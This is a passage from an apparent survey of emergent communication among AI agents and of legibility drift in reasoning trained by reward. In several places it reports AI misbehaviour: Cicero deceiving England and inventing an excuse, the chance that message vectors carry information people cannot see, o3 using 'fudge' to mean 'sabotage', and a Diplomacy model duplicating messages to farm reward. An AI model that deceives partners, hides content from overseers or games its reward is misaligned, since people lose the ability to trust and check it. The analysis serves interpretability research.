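Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception*, using records of its games. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. A change of plan can't explain this, because the agreement with Germany came first.

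The published design leaves at least two ways for this to happen. The filter for contradictions missed about a third of them, and the planner supplied moves only for the current turn. Moves for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, who often deceive each other.

In another game, Cicero was offline for ten minutes and then said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Planned moves can tie a message about Bulgaria to what Cicero is going to do there, but nothing in the system connected "girlfriend" to any fact about Cicero. Cicero probably wrote the sentence because a human player would be likely to write it.

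Park and colleagues chose their examples from the records, so the examples show that Cicero deceived people but not how often. *Diplomacy* also rewards players for hiding hostile plans. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that Cicero deceived people because it pursued goals through dialogue in such a game, even though its developers had aimed for honesty. For example, the filter that rejected messages that would hurt Cicero's position in the game could remove an honest warning of an attack and let a friendly remark through. As with "Mike has a hat", each message could be ordinary English, and even true, while the choice to send it depended on something the recipient did not know.

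## Agent teams trained to speak in human phrases

Unlike agents in a referential game, whose only job is to communicate a description, agents in a team also have to move, search and divide up the work, and they can sometimes do this almost as well without messages. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a six-by-six grid, where each agent sent a 0 or a 1 at every step. The agents succeeded in 89.4% of games with their own messages and in 88.6% when the researchers replaced every message with 0. Even when the agents could see only nearby cells, the difference was less than two percentage points. The messages still seemed to influence how the agents moved, since one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after a 0 and 4.5% of the time after a 1.

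A high team score is weak evidence that the agents' messages matter, and even weaker evidence that a person would understand them. Researchers have tried to give the messages meaning by training agents on a second goal besides reward.

### Describing without human words

One such goal uses no human language. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, required each message to contain enough information to reconstruct what the speaker saw. A network turns the speaker's view into a list of features φ, and an encoder compresses these into a few discrete symbols. A decoder then tries to recover the features from the symbols. Its output is φ̂, and training reduces the squared error

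‖φ − φ̂‖²

Reward trains the agents to act on the messages they receive, but not to choose symbols.

The researchers tested this in three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph and must name the kind of object in the other's. In the second, two agents must open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents must all reach a goal. They can do this without messages, but more slowly. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

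| What trains the messages | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Reaching the goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.08 | 0.12 | 169 |
| Reward | 0.10 | 0.17 | 185 |
| Reward, with added incentives to send and use information | 0.14 | 0.73 | 158 |
| Reconstruction | 0.35 | 0.98 | 104 |

When Lin and colleagues also trained the speaker with reward, the agents did worse in the first two tasks and about the same in the third. The researchers suspect that learning to speak and to listen by trial and error at the same time made training less stable.

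Reconstruction makes a message informative, but it doesn't determine which symbol stands for what. In the small world of boxes and circles, all 24 unambiguous codes allow perfect reconstruction. Each agent on a team trains its own encoder, so, as Lin and colleagues put it, agents "need not use the same symbols to mean the same things". A listening agent can learn a separate code for each teammate because each teammate's message arrives in its own slot. A person joining the team would also have to learn each agent's code separately.

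### Pulling messages towards sentences

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, used sentences to shape the messages. Their system, LangGround, works as follows:

1. Agents that run on GPT-4 play the task through a text interface. At each turn, they choose an action and write a message to their teammates.
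2. An embedding model, which gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, turns each message into a vector of 256 numbers.
3. Much smaller agents learn the same task by reward, and their messages are also vectors of 256 numbers. Training pulls each message towards the sentence that a GPT-4 agent wrote when it had the same observation and took the same action.
4. To translate a message, the system finds the stored sentence with the closest vector.

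The training loss is

reward loss + λ · Σ [1 − cos(c, h)]

where c is the agent's message, h is the vector of the matching sentence, and the sum covers all agents and steps. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Situations that the GPT-4 agents never met have no matching sentence, so they don't affect the messages. If λ is too high, the agents fail to learn the task, and if it is too low, their messages don't come to resemble the sentences.

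In one task, three predators search a five-by-five grid for prey that stays still. They can see neighbouring cells in the easier version but only their own cell in the harder one. In the other task, three agents look for five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb requires up to three wire cutters of different colours, used in the right order, and each agent carries only two of the three colours, so they have to help each other. The datasets contained between 1,893 and 2,550 messages per task.

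Li and colleagues compared LangGround with agents that had no messages, agents that learned their messages from reward alone, an autoencoder system like the one above, and two systems with invented symbols. In the easier search, LangGround performed about as well as the autoencoder and the reward-only agents. In the harder one, it matched the autoencoder and beat the rest. LangGround also needed the fewest steps to deal with the bombs. Each method had only three training runs, but the sentences did not seem to make the agents worse at their tasks. Li and colleagues think the sentences also helped the agents act well, because they came from GPT-4 agents that played competently.

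### How close the messages came

The researchers removed four prey locations from training in the harder search to test whether the language extended to new situations. When the prey later appeared in those locations, the agents' messages had cosine similarities of 0.78 to 0.82 with the sentences GPT-4 agents had written for the same situations.

These similarities can hide serious mistakes. For prey at (1,1), the example that Li and colleagues give translates as "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture", which names the wrong cell. Their example for prey at (1,3) names the right cell. Yet the average cosine was 0.81 for both locations, and the BLEU score was higher for (1,1), at 41, than for (1,3), at 27. A person who relied on the first message would go to the wrong place, but neither measure gives much weight to a single digit.

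The language also extends better when more situations have sentences. On a ten-by-ten grid, agents trained with sentences for three quarters of the situations had an average cosine of 0.67 in the remaining ones, compared with 0.19 for agents trained with sentences for only a quarter.

The lookup can also make messages seem more human than they are. It always returns a fluent sentence, even when the vector is far from it, but the other agents receive the vector itself. If a vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with the vector of its closest sentence, it also has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that sentence's vector. The lookup discards this component, but the agents could use it to convey something a person never sees, much as agents in the caption experiments conveyed extra information through their choice among true captions. To test this, one could replace each vector with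 that of its closest sentence and check whether the team slows down.

### Learning words while learning to act

Agents that send actual words can't hide information in this way. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to write short descriptions of what they see and to interpret those of their teammates. Their system, LAMARL, combines four losses:

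loss = β₁ · policy loss + β₂ · value loss + β₃ · captioning loss + β₄ · matching loss

- The policy loss trains the agent to choose actions that bring more reward.
- The value loss trains it to predict how much reward will follow.
- The captioning loss is −Σ log p(next word | observation, earlier words), so it falls as the correct description becomes more probable.
- The matching loss trains two networks, one for observations and one for descriptions, to give similar vectors to pairs that belong together and different vectors to pairs that don't.

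Each β is 1 divided by the size of its loss in the previous round of training, which keeps any one loss from dominating. The two language losses train the parts of the network that write and read words. They apply throughout training, so the agents keep seeing correct examples as they learn from reward.

The correct descriptions come from a hand-written program. In a task where four agents hunt two moving prey, the program uses six words: "prey", "north", "south", "east", "west" and "center". Other tasks add words for gems and colours, for a total of up to 11. The designers chose words for what matters in each task, so the agents did not have to discover what was worth mentioning.

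Toquebiau and colleagues tested LAMARL on five tasks, including gathering resources that need up to three agents and moving to landmarks that only the partner knows about. Over seven runs per method, LAMARL had the best final performance in all five tasks and learned fastest in three. They compared it with agents that sent no messages and three kinds of agents that sent vectors: one trained on reward alone, one with an autoencoder and one based on LangGround. The LangGround version was usually the best of these, but in a task where two agents look for landmarks of the same colour, it did about as badly as agents with no messages. Its messages had only four numbers, compared with 256 in the original, so this is not a fair test of the original LangGround.

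Better communication only partly explains LAMARL's success. In the hunting task, agents that learned to describe what they saw but could not send messages did better than agents with neither language training nor messages. Agents that received perfect descriptions also did better if they had trained on language. Learning to produce descriptions seems to have helped the agents pick out the relevant information in what they saw.

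The words were also useful as messages. Agents that sent descriptions did better than those that sent their raw observations, even though the observations contained more information. Toquebiau and colleagues suggest that the short descriptions were easier to learn from.

### Success without a shared meaning

Agents may not agree on what their messages mean, even when the messages are essential and the agents always succeed. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a version of Lewis's signalling game in which two agents take turns as speaker and listener. The two states are a red and a green light, the two actions are opening and closing a switch, and a wrong action earns −1 instead of 0. The agents are in separate rooms, so the speaker can't see what the listener does. Neither knows in advance which action fits which light.

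Suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. The agents can end up with these signals:

| | Red (open) | Green (close) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A speaks, agent B listens | x | y |
| Agent B speaks, agent A listens | y | x |

Every round succeeds, even though A sends "x" to get the switch opened and closes the switch when it hears "x". The agents have learned a separate code for each direction of communication, and "x" has opposite meanings in the two codes.

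To detect this, Kondylidis and colleagues checked whether the speaker would have responded to its own signal as the listener did. In 1,000 runs with two agents, the average reward reached the maximum of 1.00, but the speaker would have given the same response as the listener in only 49% of rounds. In about 40% of the runs, the two agents interpreted the signals the same way every time, and in another 40% they never did.

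A third agent, C, can prevent this. If A interprets every message with the same code and understands both B and C, B and C must send the same signals. Since B also understands A and C, A's signals must match theirs. All three then speak alike and, since they understand each other, also listen alike. In the experiments, three agents that all interacted reached an average reward of 0.99, and the speaker would have acted as the listener did 98% of the time. When two of the three never interacted, the reward was still 0.99, but their actions matched only 50% of the time.

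This argument holds only if agents can't tell who is speaking. If they can, as in the autoencoder system of Lin and colleagues, they could learn a separate code for each partner, and a larger team would not force them to agree on one code.

Kondylidis and colleagues chose separate rooms to represent people and machines that perceive the world very differently, though no people took part. A person who trained with a single agent could develop the same pattern by learning how the agent speaks and, separately, what it responds to. Their success would show that each could predict the other's use of the signals in one direction, but not that they meant the same thing by those signals.

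### Partners from outside the team

A new partner can expose a pair's private convention because the newcomer has not adapted to it. When Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent to their trained pairs, the average reward was only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds, which means 90% of rounds succeeded. Pairs that already shared their interpretations recovered fully, but pairs with opposite codes did not, since no newcomer could understand both agents with a single code. The agents had also stopped trying random signals and actions halfway through the original training, so they had little chance of finding a code that all three could share.

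In larger tasks, performance with new partners can also drop because the agents have different habits, such as which side of the prey they approach from, even if they understand each other perfectly. Toquebiau and colleagues therefore included agents that don't exchange messages as a comparison. They tested teams of four in the hunting task, ranging from teams that had trained together to teams whose members each came from a different training run, and ran 25,000 games with each combination.

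Agents without messages did only slightly worse in mixed teams, so different habits alone did little harm. The agents that sent vectors did much worse, including the version of LangGround. LAMARL had the highest success rate in every combination and declined only moderately. Its agents had not trained together, but they had all learned their words from the same program. A human language likewise lets strangers rely on conventions that neither of them invented.

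Li and colleagues used a different kind of new partner, a GPT-4 agent that joined two trained agents. The system translated the trained agents' vectors into sentences for GPT-4, and GPT-4's sentences into vectors for the trained agents. Each mixed team played 24 games per task. The table shows the average number of steps needed; fewer is better.

| Team | Easier search | Harder search | Bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
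| LangGround only | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 only | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| LangGround and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Autoencoder and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No messages and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The autoencoder's messages have no connection to English, so they are effectively random to GPT-4. LangGround did better than the autoencoder in both searches and worse in the bomb task, but results varied so much from game to game that all three differences could be chance. In the harder search, LangGround did clearly better than agents without messages, which always used up the 20-step limit. But the autoencoder teams also did better than those agents, so the advantage may not come from understandable language.

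GPT-4 had also written the sentences that LangGround learned from, so the language was already familiar to it. People might phrase things differently or misread a sentence that GPT-4 interpreted correctly.

### What a person could say to these teams

Neither system has had a human teammate. The closest that Toquebiau and colleagues came was to insert messages such as "prey north" by hand and measure how the agents' choices changed. For each action they calculated

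(probability with the message ÷ probability without it) − 1

For example, if a message raised the chance of moving up from 20% to 30%, the result would be 0.5. The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction the message named. The effect was less clear for "west", partly because these agents already tended to move left. This is good evidence that the words influence the agents in roughly the way a person would expect, but it covers only four directions and agents from a single team.

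LAMARL's results also come entirely from template sentences. A person could tell its hunters where the prey is, but could not ask them to wait or to approach from the other side, because the templates have no words for these requests. LangGround learned from a dataset of sentences that GPT-4 composed freely, including requests such as "please move to Room 3". Its agents can receive any English sentence as a vector, but they can reply only with sentences from that dataset.

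## Translating an invented language after training

LAMARL and LangGround push agents towards human words while they learn. Another option is to let agents develop whatever code earns them reward, then translate it for people. The agents lose no reward by having to use English, but no bilingual speaker can check the translation.

### How translation can work without paired sentences

Translation programs normally learn from sentences paired with their translations. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how a program could learn without such pairs. Suppose it has three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Its English text includes "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring" and "sharks eat sharks", but nothing links a Welsh sentence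 to an English one. "Bwytaodd" probably means "eat", because both words occur in every sentence. "Siarc" probably means "sharks", because only those words occur twice in one sentence. "Eog" is the only other animal that appears with "siarc", just as "salmon" is the only other animal that appears with "sharks", so those two match. That leaves "bennog" for "herring".

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into a model in which each language describes a network of facts, such as which animal eats which. They proved that, with high probability, the most plausible translation has an error of at most a constant times

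log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m)

Here m is the number of sentences to translate, r is the number of things they mention, n is the number of things in the English text, d is the average number of English facts per thing, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two languages agree on the facts. Collecting more sentences shrinks only the second term. Halving α quadruples the first term, so translation is much harder when agents talk about things that people rarely mention. The model also assumes that each thing keeps its name from one sentence to the next, which is often untrue in invented codes.

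### From messages to captions

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, applied this kind of translation to codes from referential games. Their method works as follows:

1. A speaker and a listener train on photographs from MS COCO, with ten candidates per game and messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64.
2. The researchers record the speaker's messages, which gives them a body of text in the agents' code.
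3. They take a language model pretrained on English and train it further on the messages and on human captions, without pairing the two.
4. A program shuffles, drops or blanks some of the words in a sentence, and the model learns to restore the original. It does this in both languages.
5. The model translates captions into the code as well as it can, then learns to recover each caption from its own translation. It does the same starting from messages. As one direction improves, it supplies better practice material for the other.

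The researchers compared four games, each with a different way of choosing the other nine photographs. The table also shows the entropy of the messages, which measures how varied they are. For example, 128 equally common messages have an entropy of 7 bits. The BLEU score uses whichever of five human captions matches the translation best.

| Game | The other nine photographs | Listener right | Entropy (bits) | BLEU |
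|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | Nine different categories, none of them the target's | 78.4% | 7.71 | 9.21 |
| Category | The target's own category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 6.78 | 7.41 |
| Random | Any | 80.2% | 7.79 | 6.85 |
| Supercategory | The same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 9.27 | 6.08 |
| Untrained agents | – | 13.6% | 14.34 | 0.07 |

The code from the inter-category game was the easiest to translate. In that game, naming the main object usually rules out most of the other photographs, and human captions name it too. When all ten photographs show giraffes, a word for "giraffe" doesn't help tell them apart, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents then rely on things like camera angle, background and the size of the object, which captions mention less often.

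This should make messages about near-identical scenes the hardest to translate, yet the category game had the second-highest score. Its code was the simplest, using the fewest symbols and the most predictable messages, which probably made up for some of the mismatch with captions. The supercategory game had the most varied messages and the lowest score. Each BLEU score averages only three codes, so the order of the lower three games could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the inter-category game's lead over the random and supercategory games.

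### Where the details come from

A translator trained on captions learns what they usually contain and can add details that were not in the message. Even among the study's best-scoring examples, a dog on a bed became "a child sitting on a bed with a stuffed animal", and a red and white bus became a blue and white one. One translation added a computer mouse that was not in the picture. Levy and colleagues suggest that the model pads its translations to the usual length of a caption.

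The messages could not have carried much detail. Six symbols from a vocabulary of 64 allow about 69 billion messages, but the entropy in the category game corresponds to only about 110 equally common ones. In that game, the translator turned the symbol s44 followed by five copies of s53 into "Two men are playing a video game together", which exactly matches a human caption. The message may have identified a general type of scene, and the translator may have added the other details.

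The study included three controls:

- **Untrained agents.** Their messages produced a BLEU score of almost zero, so the method does not find captions in just any string of symbols. But this translator's output had no word sequences in common with the training text, which means that it wasn't writing ordinary captions at all. A fluent caption of the wrong photograph would score higher, because most captions share phrases like "a man on a".
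- **Chinese captions.** The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese, although it had fewer Chinese captions than agent messages to learn from. This suggests that a low score does not mean a code is meaningless. It also shows how the translator can go wrong, since a caption about two zebras on a grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field".
- **Comparison with the picture.** CLIP, the network that matches text to pictures, gave the inter-category translations an average score of 0.19. Human captions scored 0.29 and the output from untrained agents 0.15.

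Another simple control would be to score each translation against the captions of a different, randomly chosen photograph. The drop in BLEU would show how much of the score came from the message rather than from general knowledge of captions.

As another check for future work, Levy and colleagues propose translating a message into English and back, then having the listener judge how much survived. This would reveal lost information but would miss consistent swaps. A translator that always turned the code for "cat" into "dog", and "dog" back into the code for "cat", would pass. Asking a person to use the English translation to find the target among the ten photographs would catch both problems.

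*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test for longer exchanges that needs neither pictures nor human translations. The translator handles each turn of a conversation separately, and a language model judges whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order or shuffled. If the translator is inventing every turn, the model should pick the original order only about half the time. A perfect translation can also score 50% if the order of the turns doesn't matter, as when cows keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" Paradise and colleagues say it is unclear how to apply the test to image captions, so the test would not directly help with the photograph games.

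The captions also came from the same collection as the photographs in the game, so the two languages had a lot in common. Agents that control a power grid might have no comparable body of human text.

### Extracting rules instead of sentences

A list of rules is harder to read than a caption, but it can leave a gap where the code has one. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, extract such rules in four steps:

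1. Group the messages by one property of the picture, such as the first shape.
2. In each group, find the positions where the symbol never changes.
3. If several positions change together from group to group, treat them as one pattern.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in every group.

They tested this on pictures of two shapes, such as a filled circle to the right of a cross. In one set of speakers, seven of the ten symbols in each message never changed. The other three showed whether the shapes were filled and gave some information about which shapes they were. No pattern indicated where one shape was relative to the other. A translator trained on captions might still have produced "a circle above a square", because captions of such pictures normally mention position.

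Listeners among these agents found the target only 24% of the time, or up to 36% with other ways of processing the pictures. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, success was about 95%, but the rules were less useful. For one speaker, each pattern used all the changing positions to indicate a single value, such as "skateboarding", so its parts could not be interpreted separately. The method can also find only meanings that someone has labeled in advance.

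ASRD searches for symbols that never vary within a group, so it can miss rules that have exceptions. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, use CSAR, a method that better tolerates exceptions. It calculates how much the presence of each sequence of symbols reveals about the presence of each combination of labelled properties. It records the most strongly connected pair, removes that pair from the messages and repeats the search on what remains. In one game, it found that "32" meant a circle and "7, 7" meant "not blue".

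Boldt and Mortensen first tested CSAR on artificial codes whose meanings they knew, and it recovered the form-meaning pairs much better than standard word-alignment methods. In the five agent codes they then analysed, the average unit was between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols long, so it is risky to treat each symbol as a word. In all five codes, the forms for one meaning also varied more than the meanings of one form. Reward explains this well, since agents lose reward when ambiguous messages cause mistakes but not when they use extra synonyms.

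### Matching what a listener would believe

An earlier approach compares messages with human sentences by their effect on a listener's beliefs. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) worked with agents that send vectors, which they call "neuralese". In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection. The researchers recorded people playing the same game to estimate how likely they were to use each phrase in each situation.

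Suppose an agent sends a certain message only when it is about to enter an intersection. People in that situation might usually say "ok" and only occasionally "crossing now". Choosing the most common phrase would give "ok", which people also say in many other situations. "Crossing now" is a better translation because a listener would infer the same thing from it as from the agent's message.

To find such phrases, the method first calculates the belief β(z), which is the probability of each possible situation of the speaker given message z and what the listener can see. It then chooses the human phrase h with the lowest average value of

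KL(β(z) ‖ β(h))

If this average is at most D, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a listener who acts as well as possible on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. With D = 0.005, for instance, the loss is at most 0.1.

Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because matching actions can produce false translations. In one of their examples, the agents have a word for "hexagon", while the other language distinguishes only shapes with "few" sides from shapes with "many". The listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever but gives it a false belief about the shape. "Many" is the more accurate translation, even though it makes the listener pull the wrong lever.

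In the driving game, the researchers tested whether a listener could use a translated message to tell which of two situations the speaker was in. A model of a human listener was right 57% of the time with belief matching, 45% with the most common phrase, 50% with random phrases, and 77% with messages from people. The translations therefore conveyed only a little about the speaker's situation. The model listener agreed with real people on only 77% of judgements in this game.

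When the researchers replayed human drivers' moves and translated their messages for an agent, 67% of the drives succeeded with belief matching, compared with 64% with random translations. The small difference suggests that the agent could often avoid a collision without understanding the messages, so this test is a weak measure of translation quality.

### Agent messages as training material

Agents' messages can also help train models of human languages, even if nobody translates them. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 2 million symbols from a referential game, then on 2 million words or word parts of a human language. Across ten languages, training on the game's symbols first lowered perplexity by an average of 24.6% compared with training on the human language alone.

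Most of the benefit remained when the researchers shuffled the symbols within each message. With 15 million symbols of agent messages, perplexity in Romanian fell from 265 to 198 in the original order and to 211 when shuffled. Messages from an untrained speaker raised it to 313, so the game gave the messages some useful structure. But the model never saw the photographs, and it could learn which symbols tend to occur together without learning what any of them stood for.

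Increasing the agent messages from 2 million to 30 million symbols lowered perplexity by only another 2.4%, compared with 23.8% for the same increase in Spanish text. Agent messages are therefore most useful when human text is scarce. Lowe and colleagues had found that inventing a code first did little to prepare agents for a human language. Here, though, a new model learned from the messages, which worked better than retraining the speaker, even when the two had the same design.

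The game can also serve as training, as in the translation work of Downey and colleagues mentioned earlier. In the better version of their image game, the speaker received an English caption and expressed it in one of the two languages being translated. This version raised the average BLEU score for Nepali and English from 3.60 to 4.14, a gain of 15% but only about half a point. When the speaker instead received only the picture, the average score for Sinhala and English fell from 2.95 to 0.04. Downey and colleagues suspect that the speaker had learned to write from picture features that were unlike the text features it later had to translate from.

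## Language models trained by reward: drift in text and messages without words

Language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) face a similar incentive to the agents in the translation game. Because a program checks only the final answer, the reward is the same whether or not a person could follow the reasoning before it. That reasoning works like a message from the model to itself, since each new word depends on the words before it.

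### What a reward for answers allows

Sullivan and Koller analyse this situation mathematically. In their account, a model's expected reward on a problem x is the probability that it gives the correct answer y:

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) · π(y|x, z)

The sum covers every possible reasoning text z, readable or not. Training can therefore shift probability from a clear explanation to a garbled one without penalty, as long as the garbled one leads to the same answer.

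They prove three theorems about drift, measured as the KL divergence from human writing to the model's:

- RLVR alone sets no upper limit on drift.
- Supervised training on examples does set a finite limit.
- Whatever limit someone places on drift, some higher limit would allow more reward.

The proofs assume a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. They also assume that people, the training examples and the model all give every possible text at least a tiny probability, and that for every problem, some answers are more likely than others to count as correct. They treat RLVR as any series of models whose expected reward never falls, and supervised training as any series whose fit to the examples never gets worse.

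The first theorem can be illustrated with a model that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but it pushes the probability of everything people normally write towards zero, so the divergence grows without limit. Supervised training rules this out because its examples include ordinary human text, and a model that almost never wrote such text would fit them worse than it did at the start.

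These two theorems concern what training can produce, which may be far from what it usually produces. A particular supervised run could drift further than a particular RLVR run. Sullivan and Koller also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

### Does more reward require less readable text?

Sullivan and Koller take the third theorem to suggest that keeping a model's reasoning readable will reduce its performance on the hardest problems. But the proof depends on the answers, not the reasoning. The best possible policy never gives a wrong answer, while people sometimes do, so the policy gives zero probability to some of what people write, which makes the divergence infinite.

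Suppose that people solve a problem 60% of the time. A model copies their correct solutions 99.9% of the time and their incorrect ones 0.1% of the time. Its drift is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.999) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.001) ≈ 2.1

If the model copies an incorrect solution only once in a million attempts, its drift rises to about 4.9, even though people could have written every word of its text. The drift rises only because the model makes fewer mistakes than people do.

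Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model kept to human reasoning on a problem people can't solve, it would have to give right answers after wrong reasoning, so its words must have changed meaning. But they also assume that every text has some probability, including a clear and correct proof that people would hardly ever find, and a model could learn to write that proof. The theorem therefore shows that earning reward conflicts with behaving like people, including making their mistakes. It does not settle whether readable reasoning earns less reward, and the paper does not test this experimentally.

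### Three small models

Sullivan and Koller compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, five times with RLVR and five times on worked solutions.

To measure readability, the researchers cut each reasoning text off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other language models then guessed the answer the trained model went on to give. These models did not see the problem, so they had to rely on the reasoning. In a second test, the readers were the other four models from the same kind of training.

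The table shows accuracy and the area between the readability curves for RLVR and supervised training. A negative area means the RLVR text was harder to follow.

| Model | Right before training | Right after supervised training | Right after RLVR | Difference for outside readers | Difference for sibling models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
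| Qwen | 61% | 63% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The first column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because untrained models tend to keep inventing new problems after they answer. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their text became harder to follow, while Qwen's did not. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because it rests on three models that also differ in other ways.

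The changes were mild. In one problem, a dog's grooming costs $100 before a discount, and a Llama model trained with RLVR called this "the total cost of the dog". Another text contained the equation "2 − 25 = 23", which has the right result but the first two numbers swapped. A person could follow both with a little effort.

The test also measures how early a reader can guess the answer, which depends only partly on language. A wordy text that puts its calculation near the end will score badly even if every sentence is clear. Differences in accuracy are a less likely explanation, because the results for Llama and Gemma were similar when the researchers compared models with about the same accuracy.

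Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs also understood each other less well than models from different supervised runs did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifts in its own direction, much as separate pairs of agents invent different codes. However, the supervised models had an advantage in this comparison because they all imitated the same solutions. Testing the RLVR models on text from supervised models would show whether they were just worse at understanding text in general.

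The models used the reasoning they wrote. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text of similar length from another problem, the probability of its original answer fell in every run.

### The price of a private code

Sullivan and Koller's theorems cover training on reward alone, but developers can add a KL penalty. As with an agent that takes a language model's advice, the best policy then weights each text by its original probability times exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model can write either a plain sentence, with an original probability of 0.999 and a reward of 0.8, or a private code, with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1. The odds of using the code are

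(0.001/0.999) · exp(0.2/β)

| β | Share of texts in code | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 44% | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.99 |

The code goes abruptly from rare to dominant as β falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the two texts are equally common at about β = 0.029. Making the code a thousand times less likely initially lowers this point only to about 0.014, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability.

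The policy changes only because the code earns more. If the plain sentence also earned 1, the model would keep using it 99.9% of the time at any β. The important question for long reasoning texts is therefore how often an unreadable text earns more than every readable one.

### Reports on larger models

The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero reported "poor readability and language mixing" in its reasoning, which switched between English and Chinese. According to Sullivan and Koller, penalizing this made the text more readable but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a different result for a small model. When only accuracy was rewarded, the model's consistency in using the intended language fell to zero, but adding a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy. Whether making the text readable lowers performance evidently depends on the model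 and the task. Language mixing is also an uncertain sign of drift, since bilingual people do it too.

Sullivan and Koller reproduce an excerpt from the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an evaluation by the organisation METR. It includes fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above". They also describe a study by Jose (2025) in which deleting the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably harmed performance. Those parts must have helped the models somehow, but they may have had no meaning, since deleting any long passage might disrupt a model that had learned to continue from it. Replacing the passages with random words of the same total length would better test whether they had a meaning.

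Single words can also change meaning, like "punk" for "child" in the translation game. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage". Anyone who knew this could follow the text, which would otherwise seem to describe something much milder.

People also complain about the text that models write for their users. Some call the style of Anthropic's models "Claudish", and one online translator turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The first version is partly programmers' jargon, in which "land" means to add code to a project. Such examples don't show which part of training produced the style.

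### A *Diplomacy* player trained for reward

Training several language models together would also bring back the pressure towards private conventions that affects pairs of agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that such training could lead models to develop categories that are useful to each other but don't match human ones. Its evidence comes from earlier agents, including those that drifted from English while translating captions.

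Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide a partial test with *Diplomacy*. They used reward to train the whole model, Qwen3-235B, including the part that writes messages, whereas Cicero's dialogue model had learned only from people. They used no KL penalty. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases. The paper does not describe the other agents in the game as learning alongside it.

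The researchers processed the game records with a second model and looked for text features that became more or less common during the successful training run. Garbled characters and messages in languages such as French, Italian and Russian became more common. The model also began writing in an imperial style, with royal titles and references to Napoleon. Some of the foreign languages may have been part of this role-play, since the players represent countries.

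It is unclear how noticeable these changes were. Volunteers read pairs of short excerpts and guessed which excerpt came from later in training. They were right about 48% of the time without help, but only 20% when told to look for foreign languages and 29% when told to look for garbled text. Some of the pairs in the foreign-language test contained no foreign language. The study had only one successful run and no comparison with a KL penalty, so it can't show whether a penalty would have prevented the changes.

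The model also increasingly sent the same message twice, which is easier to explain because the second copy earned it another 0.02 points. It began to write duplicate diary entries too, although these earned nothing, so a habit rewarded in one kind of writing can apparently spread to another.

### Sending vectors instead of words

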